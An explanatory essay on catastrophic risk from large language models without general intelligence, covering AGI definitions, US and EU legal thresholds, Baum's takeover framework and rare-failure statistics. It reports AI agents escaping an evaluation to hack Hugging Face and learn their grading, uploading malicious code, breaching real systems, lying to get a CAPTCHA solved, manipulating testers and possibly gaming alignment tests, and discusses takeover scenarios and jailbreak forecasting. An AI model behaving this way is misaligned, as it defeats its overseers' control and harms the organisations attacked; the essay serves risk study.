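# Catastrophic risk from large language models that lack general intelligence

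## What general intelligence and catastrophe mean here

Large language models (LLMs) are the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe concern a different kind of system, one with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means ability at or above the level of a capable adult across nearly all cognitive tasks. But LLMs already serve enormous numbers of people, companies connect them to systems that other people depend on, and some of their abilities have arrived sooner than most observers expected. Whether they could do severe and lasting harm without ever becoming generally intelligent depends a good deal on what one means by "general" and "catastrophe", and people use both words loosely.

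### Models and agents

An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which its developers train to predict text. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position the network computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of these steps:

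$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the text people actually wrote more probable. To produce an answer, a program randomly draws one token from the distribution the network computes, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

After this stage, a network mostly just continues text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and code. It can then follow instructions, work through long chains of reasoning and use tools such as a search engine. Many current models also take in images and sound but are still called large language models.

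A chatbot is an LLM whose output goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so its output takes effect directly. If a programmer wants to know why a test fails, a chatbot offers a suggestion, while an agent opens the files, edits a line, runs the test, gets the error message back as new input, and tries again until the test passes or time runs out. The chatbot and the agent can have identical weights, but a person doesn't necessarily review the agent's output before it takes effect.

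### Competing definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese essay on when AGI can be said to have arrived, points out that this definition requires autonomy, breadth of work and better-than-human results, but not consciousness or humanlike thinking. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers instead proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it, separates depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). On such a grid AGI is a matter of degree, so it makes less sense to ask what day it arrives.

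The most measurable definition is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The paper takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI. Each broad ability splits into narrower ones with their own tests, many of them adapted from tests for people, such as recalling a story after a delay, rotating a shape mentally, or finding a path through a maze. There is no automatic grader, but anyone can give the tasks to a model and judge the answers.

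| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

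Both models scored zero in the memory row because neither could retain new information from one session to the next. Practitioners get around this by putting everything relevant into the model's input each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area compensates for a gap in another and makes the system look more general than it is.

Whether 57% is the right summary is another matter. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, since they let a system collect points for speed while it retains nothing, and asks whether such a system can be generally intelligent at all. *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* turns a similar worry into arithmetic. Instead of the ordinary average of the ten scores $s_i$, it uses the generalized mean

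$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where a smaller exponent $p$ lets strengths compensate less for weaknesses. At $p=1$ this is the plain average, 57% for GPT-5. At $p=\tfrac12$ the same row of scores gives about 49%. As $p$ approaches zero the result falls to zero, because one of the ten scores is zero. Combining the results over a range of exponents puts GPT-5 at about 24%. (That calculation started from a slightly different early total of 58%.) So one set of test results supports both "more than halfway" and "less than a quarter", depending on how far one thinks brilliance in mathematics can make up for amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues half concede the point: they advise people to report the whole profile and warn that the single number can mislead.

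In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no official score for any newer model. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and its *ECI frontier trend* puts GPT-4 at 126, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at 162. Those points do not convert into percentages of AGI, but a score from 2025 understates current models.

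### Where models stand

As of December 2026, LLMs have proved famous open conjectures and regularly finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their performance is also strangely uneven. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which imitates ordinary office processes. 吴 interprets this as a gap between tasks with clear rules and checkable answers and tasks with long procedures and vague goals, which fits the scores reasonably well.

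Astra is also unreliable on long tasks. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that it can work unaided for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. The same article describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own. It fell behind on the rent, granted staff leave carelessly, and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how hard it has become to say exactly what a score measures. The test puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for Astra: 62.7% with the standard test software, and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The adapter supplies a kind of memory, an area in which the 2025 models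 scored zero. It is unclear whether this fixes the weakness or only works around it. The distinction may not matter much for the consequences, because the people who use these models will run them with the adapter. Not all models share the ability. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, lists xAI's Grok 4.7, also from September 2026, at about 10%.

### Whether current models already qualify

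Some people think AI already has general intelligence. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Astra's most impressive score was on ARC Prize's benchmark, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

Four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a more careful case in a *Nature* comment earlier in 2026. According to Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, they take general intelligence to require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth in each, but not perfection or mastery of everything, since no human has either. They set out three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation and basic literacy,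 expert work such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary discovery. They argue that current models meet the first two, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much less evidence. The theorems that models have proved since then look much like evidence of the third tier.

Philosophers soon objected. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin raises the old counterexample of a look-up table big enough to return the right answer to any typed question, which nobody would call intelligent. Good output therefore cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, and Maudlin thinks we can reasonably draw conclusions from a person's answers that we would not draw from a computer's. Daniel Story argues that the definition is applied inconsistently, because the four dismiss the demand for a body as anthropocentric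 after starting from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which is also anthropocentric. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same thing.

Another objection is that present LLMs do not form independent goals or act unprompted. Chen and colleagues grant this, but reply that the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when asked. That may work as an argument about the word "intelligence", but it leaves out independent goals, the property that matters most in traditional stories of AI catastrophe. The psychometric definition has a related gap. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the definition excludes autonomous agency without specifying whether performance on request is meant to be enough.

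This dispute has no agreed test and perhaps never will, but we can assess harm without one. Maudlin's look-up table would be just as dangerous as a genius if one of its entries were a working recipe for a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues' own paper lists kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One is "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Another is "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out complex attacks on power grids or financial systems. Neither needs a good score for hearing or long-term memory.

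So the best question is what models like these could do even if they never become general. People who agree with Chen and colleagues can drop the label "lacking general intelligence" and still ask what models with roughly today's mix of strengths and gaps could do, without assuming the all-round competence and independent goals of the traditional scenario.

### How bad, and for how long

"Catastrophe" covers an even wider range than "AGI". It helps to keep three levels of severity apart.

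A large accident causes tens to thousands of deaths, or billions of dollars in losses, but society recovers. An example is the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. A global catastrophe is serious damage to human well-being on a worldwide scale, such as millions of deaths. The usual example is the influenza pandemic of 1918. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The boundaries are rough (a disaster with 200,000 deaths falls between the first two), but the levels differ so much in scale that an argument for one rarely applies to the next. For example, we can infer little about the risk of extinction from evidence that a chatbot could contribute to a hundred deaths.

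Whether a harm is long-term is a separate property, irreversibility. Even a terrible loss may heal, and a modest one may not. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and the world's population and economy recovered. A small toy model shows why the distinction matters. Let a harm take away a share $L_0$ of what society would otherwise have each year, and let society repair the remaining damage at a rate $r$ per year. The total loss over all time is

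$$\int_0^\infty L_0e^{-rt}\,dt=\frac{L_0}{r}$$

A 20% loss repaired at 10% a year adds up to the equivalent of losing everything for two years. The total from a 1% loss that nobody repairs passes that figure after 200 years and keeps growing. Real societies do not recover along exact exponential curves. Still, the total in the formula depends as much on $r$ as on $L_0$, though most discussion of AI disasters is about $L_0$.

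Existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition. At lower levels of severity, reversibility depends on whether people can switch the system off, restore the data or rebuild the institution. Some steps with LLMs cannot be undone even though they are not harms in themselves. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A lasting loss could come from one overwhelming event (decisive risk) or from smaller harms that weaken society until it no longer recovers (accumulative risk).

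### Where the law draws its lines

Legislators have had to write down what they mean by catastrophic risk from AI, and they have managed it without AGI. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the clearest case. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must do at least one of the following:

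- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Information that is already public in much the same form does not count. A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and developers with annual revenues above $500 million have heavier duties. The closest requirement to general intelligence in the definitions is that the model be "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, which any commercial LLM would seem to meet.

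New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at a "critical harm" of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), replaced this with California's definition almost word for word. It now covers a single incident that involves the same list of behaviours and either kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The computing threshold is $10^{26}$ operations, as in California. New York requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and both states require a report within 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger. The bill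 sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states set the threshold for "catastrophic" near the bottom of the range given above for a large accident. A million deaths is 20,000 times as many as fifty. The definitions are also narrow in what they cover. If a model in a hospital's software gave sixty patients the wrong dose by mistake, probably no item on the list would apply, because an error is neither murder nor an escape from control. A thousand separate incidents with one death each would not qualify either, because the deaths must result from a single incident.

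*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and do a wide range of tasks competently, but the definition does not compare it with humans.

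Since nobody can measure such capabilities directly, the Act adds a proxy. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and amend the threshold as technology changes. Providers can contest the presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that this leaves "systemic risk" a flexible and uncertain legal category, which seems fair. But the European definition, unlike the American ones, accounts for the fact that a fault in one widely used model can spread to everything built on it.

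An LLM without general intelligence could cause these levels of harm in three main ways. The first is scale, where a rare fault occurs often because a model answers so many requests, or in many places at once because so many people use the same model. The second is integration, where a model's outputs trigger actions in hospitals, banks or power grids, or by other agents. The third is a capability jump, where a dangerous ability improves more or sooner than people expected from past trends.

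## Whether an AI catastrophe requires general intelligence

In the classic AI catastrophe scenario, AI outsmarts people, takes control of the world and uses that control in a way that kills most or all of them. This seems to require general intelligence, or something well beyond it. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) examines whether LLMs could take over, but does not first settle whether doing so requires general intelligence. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, deliberately leaves AGI and superintelligence out of the analysis because they are milestones in cognition and his question is about takeover. He lists the things an AI might need to be able to do to take over and checks how many of them LLMs could do.

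### What a takeover would need

Earlier writers had described AI takeover in two main ways, and Baum adapts both to LLMs. In one, a single system rapidly gains enormous abilities, perhaps by rewriting its own code or taking over computers, and then defeats both humanity and any rival AI. In Baum's deliberately strange example, a model whose goal is to pick the best next token converts the world's resources into a giant factory for picking tokens, killing everyone as a side effect.

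In the other scenario, many systems take over gradually. Companies give LLMs control of more and more of the economy, including the computers that run industry, infrastructure and the military. For a while this brings growth and large profits. By the time the models start to behave erratically, people can no longer remove them without wrecking the systems that keep people alive, and eventually people lose access to what they need to survive. No single model has to be brilliant, so this is probably the more relevant scenario for AI without general intelligence.

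Baum's list has seven characteristics:

| Characteristic | What the AI would have to do | LLMs in 2024, in Baum's view |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increase its own abilities, for example by getting more computing power or changing its code | Possible in narrow areas such as coding problems |
| Strategizing | Plan towards distant goals against intelligent opposition | Poor even at basic tasks |
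| Social manipulation | Get people to help it, knowingly or not | Promising, but prone to making things up |
| Hacking | Exploit security flaws for its own purposes | Useful to human hackers, not autonomous |
| Technology research | Lead the development of new technology, such as weapons | A tool for human scientists |
| Economic productivity | Earn money, or automate so much that humans become unnecessary | Promising, but too error-prone to run an economy |
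| Dangerous goals | Pursue aims that lead to takeover and catastrophe | Unclear |

He then compresses the list into a formula:

$$R=P_T(C_1,\dots,C_6)\times P_K(C_7)$$

$R$ is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. $P_T$ is the probability that an AI could take over, which depends on the first six characteristics in the table, $C_1$ to $C_6$. $P_K$ is the probability that an AI with that ability would take over and cause a catastrophe, which depends on its goals, $C_7$. Baum doesn't assign numbers to these terms. The abilities support one another, so $P_T$ isn't simply the product of six probabilities. An AI that persuades an employee to reveal a password has less need to find a flaw in the software, and one that earns money can rent more computers. But an AI that can't plan may have little use for its other abilities.

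Baum judged that $P_T$ for the LLMs of the time was low, "perhaps very low", mainly because they planned badly. In one experiment he cites, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. Even with a hint about the format, it produced "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we". He did not put the probability at zero, because models might have undiscovered abilities or might be hiding some, and because it is unclear what a takeover requires.

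He was less sure about later LLMs. He guessed that deep learning, the technique behind them, has fundamental limits that would keep the risk low, but he noted that experts disagreed and that LLMs had already produced surprises. He recommended watching the characteristics on his list for warning signs, which might justify halting research.

### The same list in 2026

Hacking has changed the most. In 2024 people used LLMs as hacking tools, but Baum was more concerned about a model that hacks for its own purposes, such as escaping restrictions. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents did roughly that. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In another incident, OpenAI agents attacked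 a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. These are weaker evidence of autonomous aims because the test set-up described a simulation with no internet access, when a misconfiguration had in fact connected Claude to the real internet. Attacking what appears to be a practice target takes skill but doesn't require any goal beyond passing the test. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

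Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who have long argued that AI is a "normal technology" rather than an uncontrollable new species, concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could get better at hacking. They still think that known precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that the agents were "still far from causing serious harm" and bad at covering their tracks.

That last point bears on strategizing, which Baum considered arguably the most important ability. An agent that can break into a company over many steps is far more capable than GPT-4, which had trouble with reversible sentences. But Baum's definition requires plans that work against intelligent opponents, and an agent that doesn't cover its tracks shows little of that ability. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reached a similarly mixed judgement about the agents that Anthropic,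 Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission, but couldn't make one very robust. Long tasks can also go wrong without an opponent, as they did for the AI shopkeeper in San Francisco.

Baum said he would worry much more about intelligence amplification if existing LLMs did most of the cutting-edge work on new ones. They may be approaching that point. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business. But 26% is less than half, and it's unclear how much of the work a model does when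 it leads a task.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how quickly models are improving. In May, METR (2026) pointed to evidence that Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the February report, was incapable of automating research and development in key fields. In November, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it still agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping competitors, removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

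LLMs have advanced most in technology research that can be done entirely on a computer. They have proved open conjectures and help to build their successors, so Baum's description of them as tools for human scientists no longer quite fits. But developing a new weapon also requires laboratories, factories and manual work, and an LLM's ability to prove theorems is poor evidence that it could handle those parts.

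There is less evidence on social manipulation and economic productivity. Baum already rated manipulation among the stronger abilities, partly because a model had reportedly claimed to be a person with impaired vision to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mention an incident from July 2026 in which an Anthropic model manipulated people during a test. They campaign against superhuman AI, and a single incident doesn't show how good models are at manipulation. The shop's losses and Astra's weak results on office work suggest that human workers will not become unnecessary soon. Baum also thought that developers' shaky finances might hold LLMs back, but Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing, also on Calvin's list, make that constraint look less serious.

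Baum's reasoning about dangerous goals is not very convincing. He suggests that an LLM's goal is to identify the best token, and that it might seize resources to get better at this. But training rewards identifying the best token, and a trained model doesn't necessarily pursue what its training rewarded. He also considers the possibility that LLMs only match patterns and would never think of seizing anything, and points out that such models probably couldn't take over either.

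The incidents of 2026 are more concrete. OpenAI's agents tried to find out how they were being graded, which OpenAI had not wanted, but this is a minor aim compared with world domination. Anthropic told Congress that misconfiguration explained its incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from the letter, according to Mowshowitz. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, considered most current LLMs "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones.

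### A low risk that depends on weakness

Anthropic has slightly raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, from "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) to low in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The company argues that the risk is low because its models probably lack strong covert abilities, severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from any misalignment that exists.

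METR staff then reviewed that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it redacted nothing.

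Baum's formula helps show why such a conclusion is fragile, although the fit isn't exact because METR considered catastrophic harm from misalignment in general. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $P_T$ is 0.001 and that $P_K$ could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.5. The risk $R$ is then at most 0.0005, so our ignorance of the model's goals hardly matters. If better models raise $P_T$ to 0.2 while we learn nothing new about goals, $R$ could be anything from 0.002 to 0.1. As in the structure METR describes, the reassurance comes almost entirely from $P_T$ being low, and developers are spending enormous sums to increase it.

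This kind of argument has the advantage that ability is easier to measure than intention, and a rise in ability can serve as a warning. METR used the same kind of argument in its May review. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the "very low" rating because other evidence showed that the model wasn't capable enough. But such a verdict needs constant renewal. Jurkovic and colleagues published theirs on 20 October, about 14 weeks after the date that Anthropic's report covered, and Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime. Ajeya Cotra, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests. Anthropic also lists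 as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that LLM agents can do many impressive things but not reliably, and that for now this unreliability protects us from a sudden takeover. Companies are working hard to make agents more reliable, because unreliable ones are bad for business.

### From talking to acting

One argument that LLMs are too weak to cause a catastrophe no longer holds. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2023) argued that LLMs had no plausible way to cause extinction, because all they do is talk, and only when someone asks them to. He argued that an LLM couldn't launch nuclear missiles or command killer robots unless people had set up the controls very foolishly. It could teach terrorists to make weapons, but only from material that a determined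 search would find anyway, and its mistakes might kill the terrorists first. It could try to persuade people to destroy themselves, but cults and despots already do that, and the first few mad suggestions would make everyone wary. Smith compared LLMs to a fake hand in a sleeve, which leads people to assume there is an arm.

By February 2026 Smith was much more worried, and *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026) explains what he had missed. He had been thinking of chatbots, which are only one way of using an LLM. Code is a language too, and in some ways an easier one to learn, because you can check whether it works. Once LLMs could write and run code from start to finish without help, they could affect anything that software controls. He now worries about disabled farm machinery and, most of all, engineered viruses. He still thinks an army of robots is some way off. To do without people, an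 AI would have to control everything from mines to chip factories and need a long memory, which current models lack.

Smith wrote in 2023 that LLMs couldn't deal with a banking system "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do". Companies then built and trained them to do exactly that kind of thing. "LLMs can only talk" had been true mostly because of what people had connected them to, and it stopped being true without any agreement that LLMs had become generally intelligent. Some of Smith's other points have held up better, such as his point that if a persuasive stranger could start a nuclear war, the main problem would be the launch procedure, with or without LLMs.

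### When people supply the planning

Baum noticed that an LLM could be part of a larger system in which other software or a person supplies the abilities it lacks. Developers had already combined LLMs with planning algorithms to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and with expert software to do chemistry.

This possibility complicates an argument by Joe Carlsmith, who thinks AI becomes existentially dangerous when one system combines three properties. The system has advanced capability in something that confers power, such as science or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans. It also has strategic awareness, meaning a reasonably accurate picture of what it could gain by acquiring power. Carlsmith argues that such a system would tend to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal.

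But a model with only the capability could also contribute to a catastrophe if a person supplied the aim. That person would break the aim into steps, make the strategic decisions and keep the operation hidden, while the model did each step better than any human could. For example, an intelligence agency could direct a model to infiltrate foreign governments' networks, with its officers deciding when to attack and when to stay hidden. Better alignment might not help, since the model needs no aims of its own and a perfectly obedient one would work just as well. In Baum's terms, people supply the strategizing and the dangerous goals, and the model needs only some of the other characteristics. If models learn to execute before they learn to plan, this danger will arrive before the one Carlsmith describes.

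The danger from an LLM that lacks general intelligence seems to be mostly an ordinary one with a better tool. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States used to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also had capability without agency, and people supplied the planning and intelligence. An LLM reduces the number of people required, which could matter a great deal. A would-be mass murderer has usually needed skilled accomplices, any of whom might refuse or go to the police, whereas a model is easy to copy and may be competent in several fields at once. The basic problem is still people misusing powerful technology, which governments have handled imperfectly for decades, and police can look for those people without understanding a model's goals.

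The argument is weaker for existential catastrophe. In this scenario, one person uses a model to gain control of infrastructure, information and weapons until the rest of humanity is permanently powerless. The model would have to help defeat every government on Earth while being unable to plan. This is an odd combination, because governments would respond, and dealing with their responses takes planning at every stage. The person in charge could do some of this planning, but one human can direct only so many agents, and the governments would have models too. These objections don't rule out a large accident or even a global catastrophe, since an attacker can kill a great many people without staying in control afterwards.

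### The missing steps to extinction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks people who predict extinction routinely skip this part. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television host Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of that within a decade above 10%.

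Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, supposes for the sake of argument that machines want to take over, are superintelligent and cannot be unplugged. He argues that someone would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every human being, and says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt so far, but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. He also complains that these writers imagine a war between humans and machines but know nothing about how war works.

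One possible reply is that nobody can predict what a much more intelligent opponent would do. Smith compared this to the position of his pet rabbits when he takes them to the vet. The reply is reasonable for a superintelligence, but it doesn't work for LLMs that lack general intelligence, because they are by assumption not generally more intelligent than us. Anyone who thinks such models could end humanity therefore does need to give Marcus the steps by which it would happen. Baum's scenarios, which he offers as illustrations rather than predictions, don't provide those steps, and neither does the version in which a person does the planning.

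Marcus doesn't extend his objection to smaller disasters. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that he warns AI will kill people and that companies can't be left to regulate themselves. A capable model could cause fifty deaths, or even fifty thousand, in far fewer steps than extinction would take, and without a takeover.

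## How rare failures become certain at large scale

A fault that almost never occurs can still hurt many people if a model answers enough requests. OpenAI's September *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by August, according to *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). In October, Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that this was 350 million more than a year earlier. Traffic through Google's API, which developers use to build its models into their own products, had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day.

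Each request is a chance for a failure, but neither company's announcement includes the number of requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) says that people query language models billions of times a day, so a billion requests is less than a day's use.

### Why clean tests prove little

Suppose each request has a small chance $p$ of producing some failure, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ requests is

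$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}$$

If a fault occurs once in a billion requests, a model that handles a billion requests a day has about a 63% chance of failing at least once on a given day. The average is one failure a day, but some days would have two or three, and 37% would have none. Over five billion requests, the chance of at least one failure is above 99%. If the fault occurs once in a million requests, a billion requests produce about 1,000 failures, and the chance of having none is negligible.

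Whether failures are independent does not change their average number, $np$, but it does affect how they cluster, which matters a great deal for catastrophic risk.

The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn from testing. If $m$ test requests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below roughly $3/m$. A million tests without a failure are compatible with about 3,000 failures in the next billion requests. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect that failures nobody saw during development will become prominent once the public uses a model.

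### Forecasting failures from a small test

Nobody can run billions of tests before every release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to get more information out of a small test.

A model draws its answers at random, so it may refuse the same forbidden request 999 times and comply once. A tester who asks only once will almost certainly see a refusal. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

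From these probabilities $p(x_i)$ they define two risks for a deployment of $n$ queries. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, roughly the success rate of the best jailbreak (a prompt that someone writes to get round a model's refusals). Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr)$$

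This is the earlier formula with a different $p$ for each query. The probability of at least one failure can be close to 100% even when the riskiest query is very unlikely to cause one. For example, if 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, at least one failure is almost certain.

Much of the risk often comes from the few most dangerous queries, which a small test probably doesn't contain. To estimate how dangerous they are, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which has no upper or lower limit. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare maxima, suggests that the logarithm of this share may be close to a straight line among the highest scores:

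$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. One query in $n$ scores above the point where $S=1/n$, so the forecasts for the score and the elicitation probability are

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

$Q(n)$ is then the forecast of worst-query risk among $n$ queries. This is called the Gumbel-tail method, after the Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the largest value in a big sample.

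As an invented example of how quickly the forecast can rise, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. If the line stays straight, one query in 10,000 will be above about 1 in 460, one in 100,000 above 1 in 60, and one in a million above 1 in 15. A tester with 1,000 queries would see almost only refusals, but a million queries would probably include one that worked fairly often.

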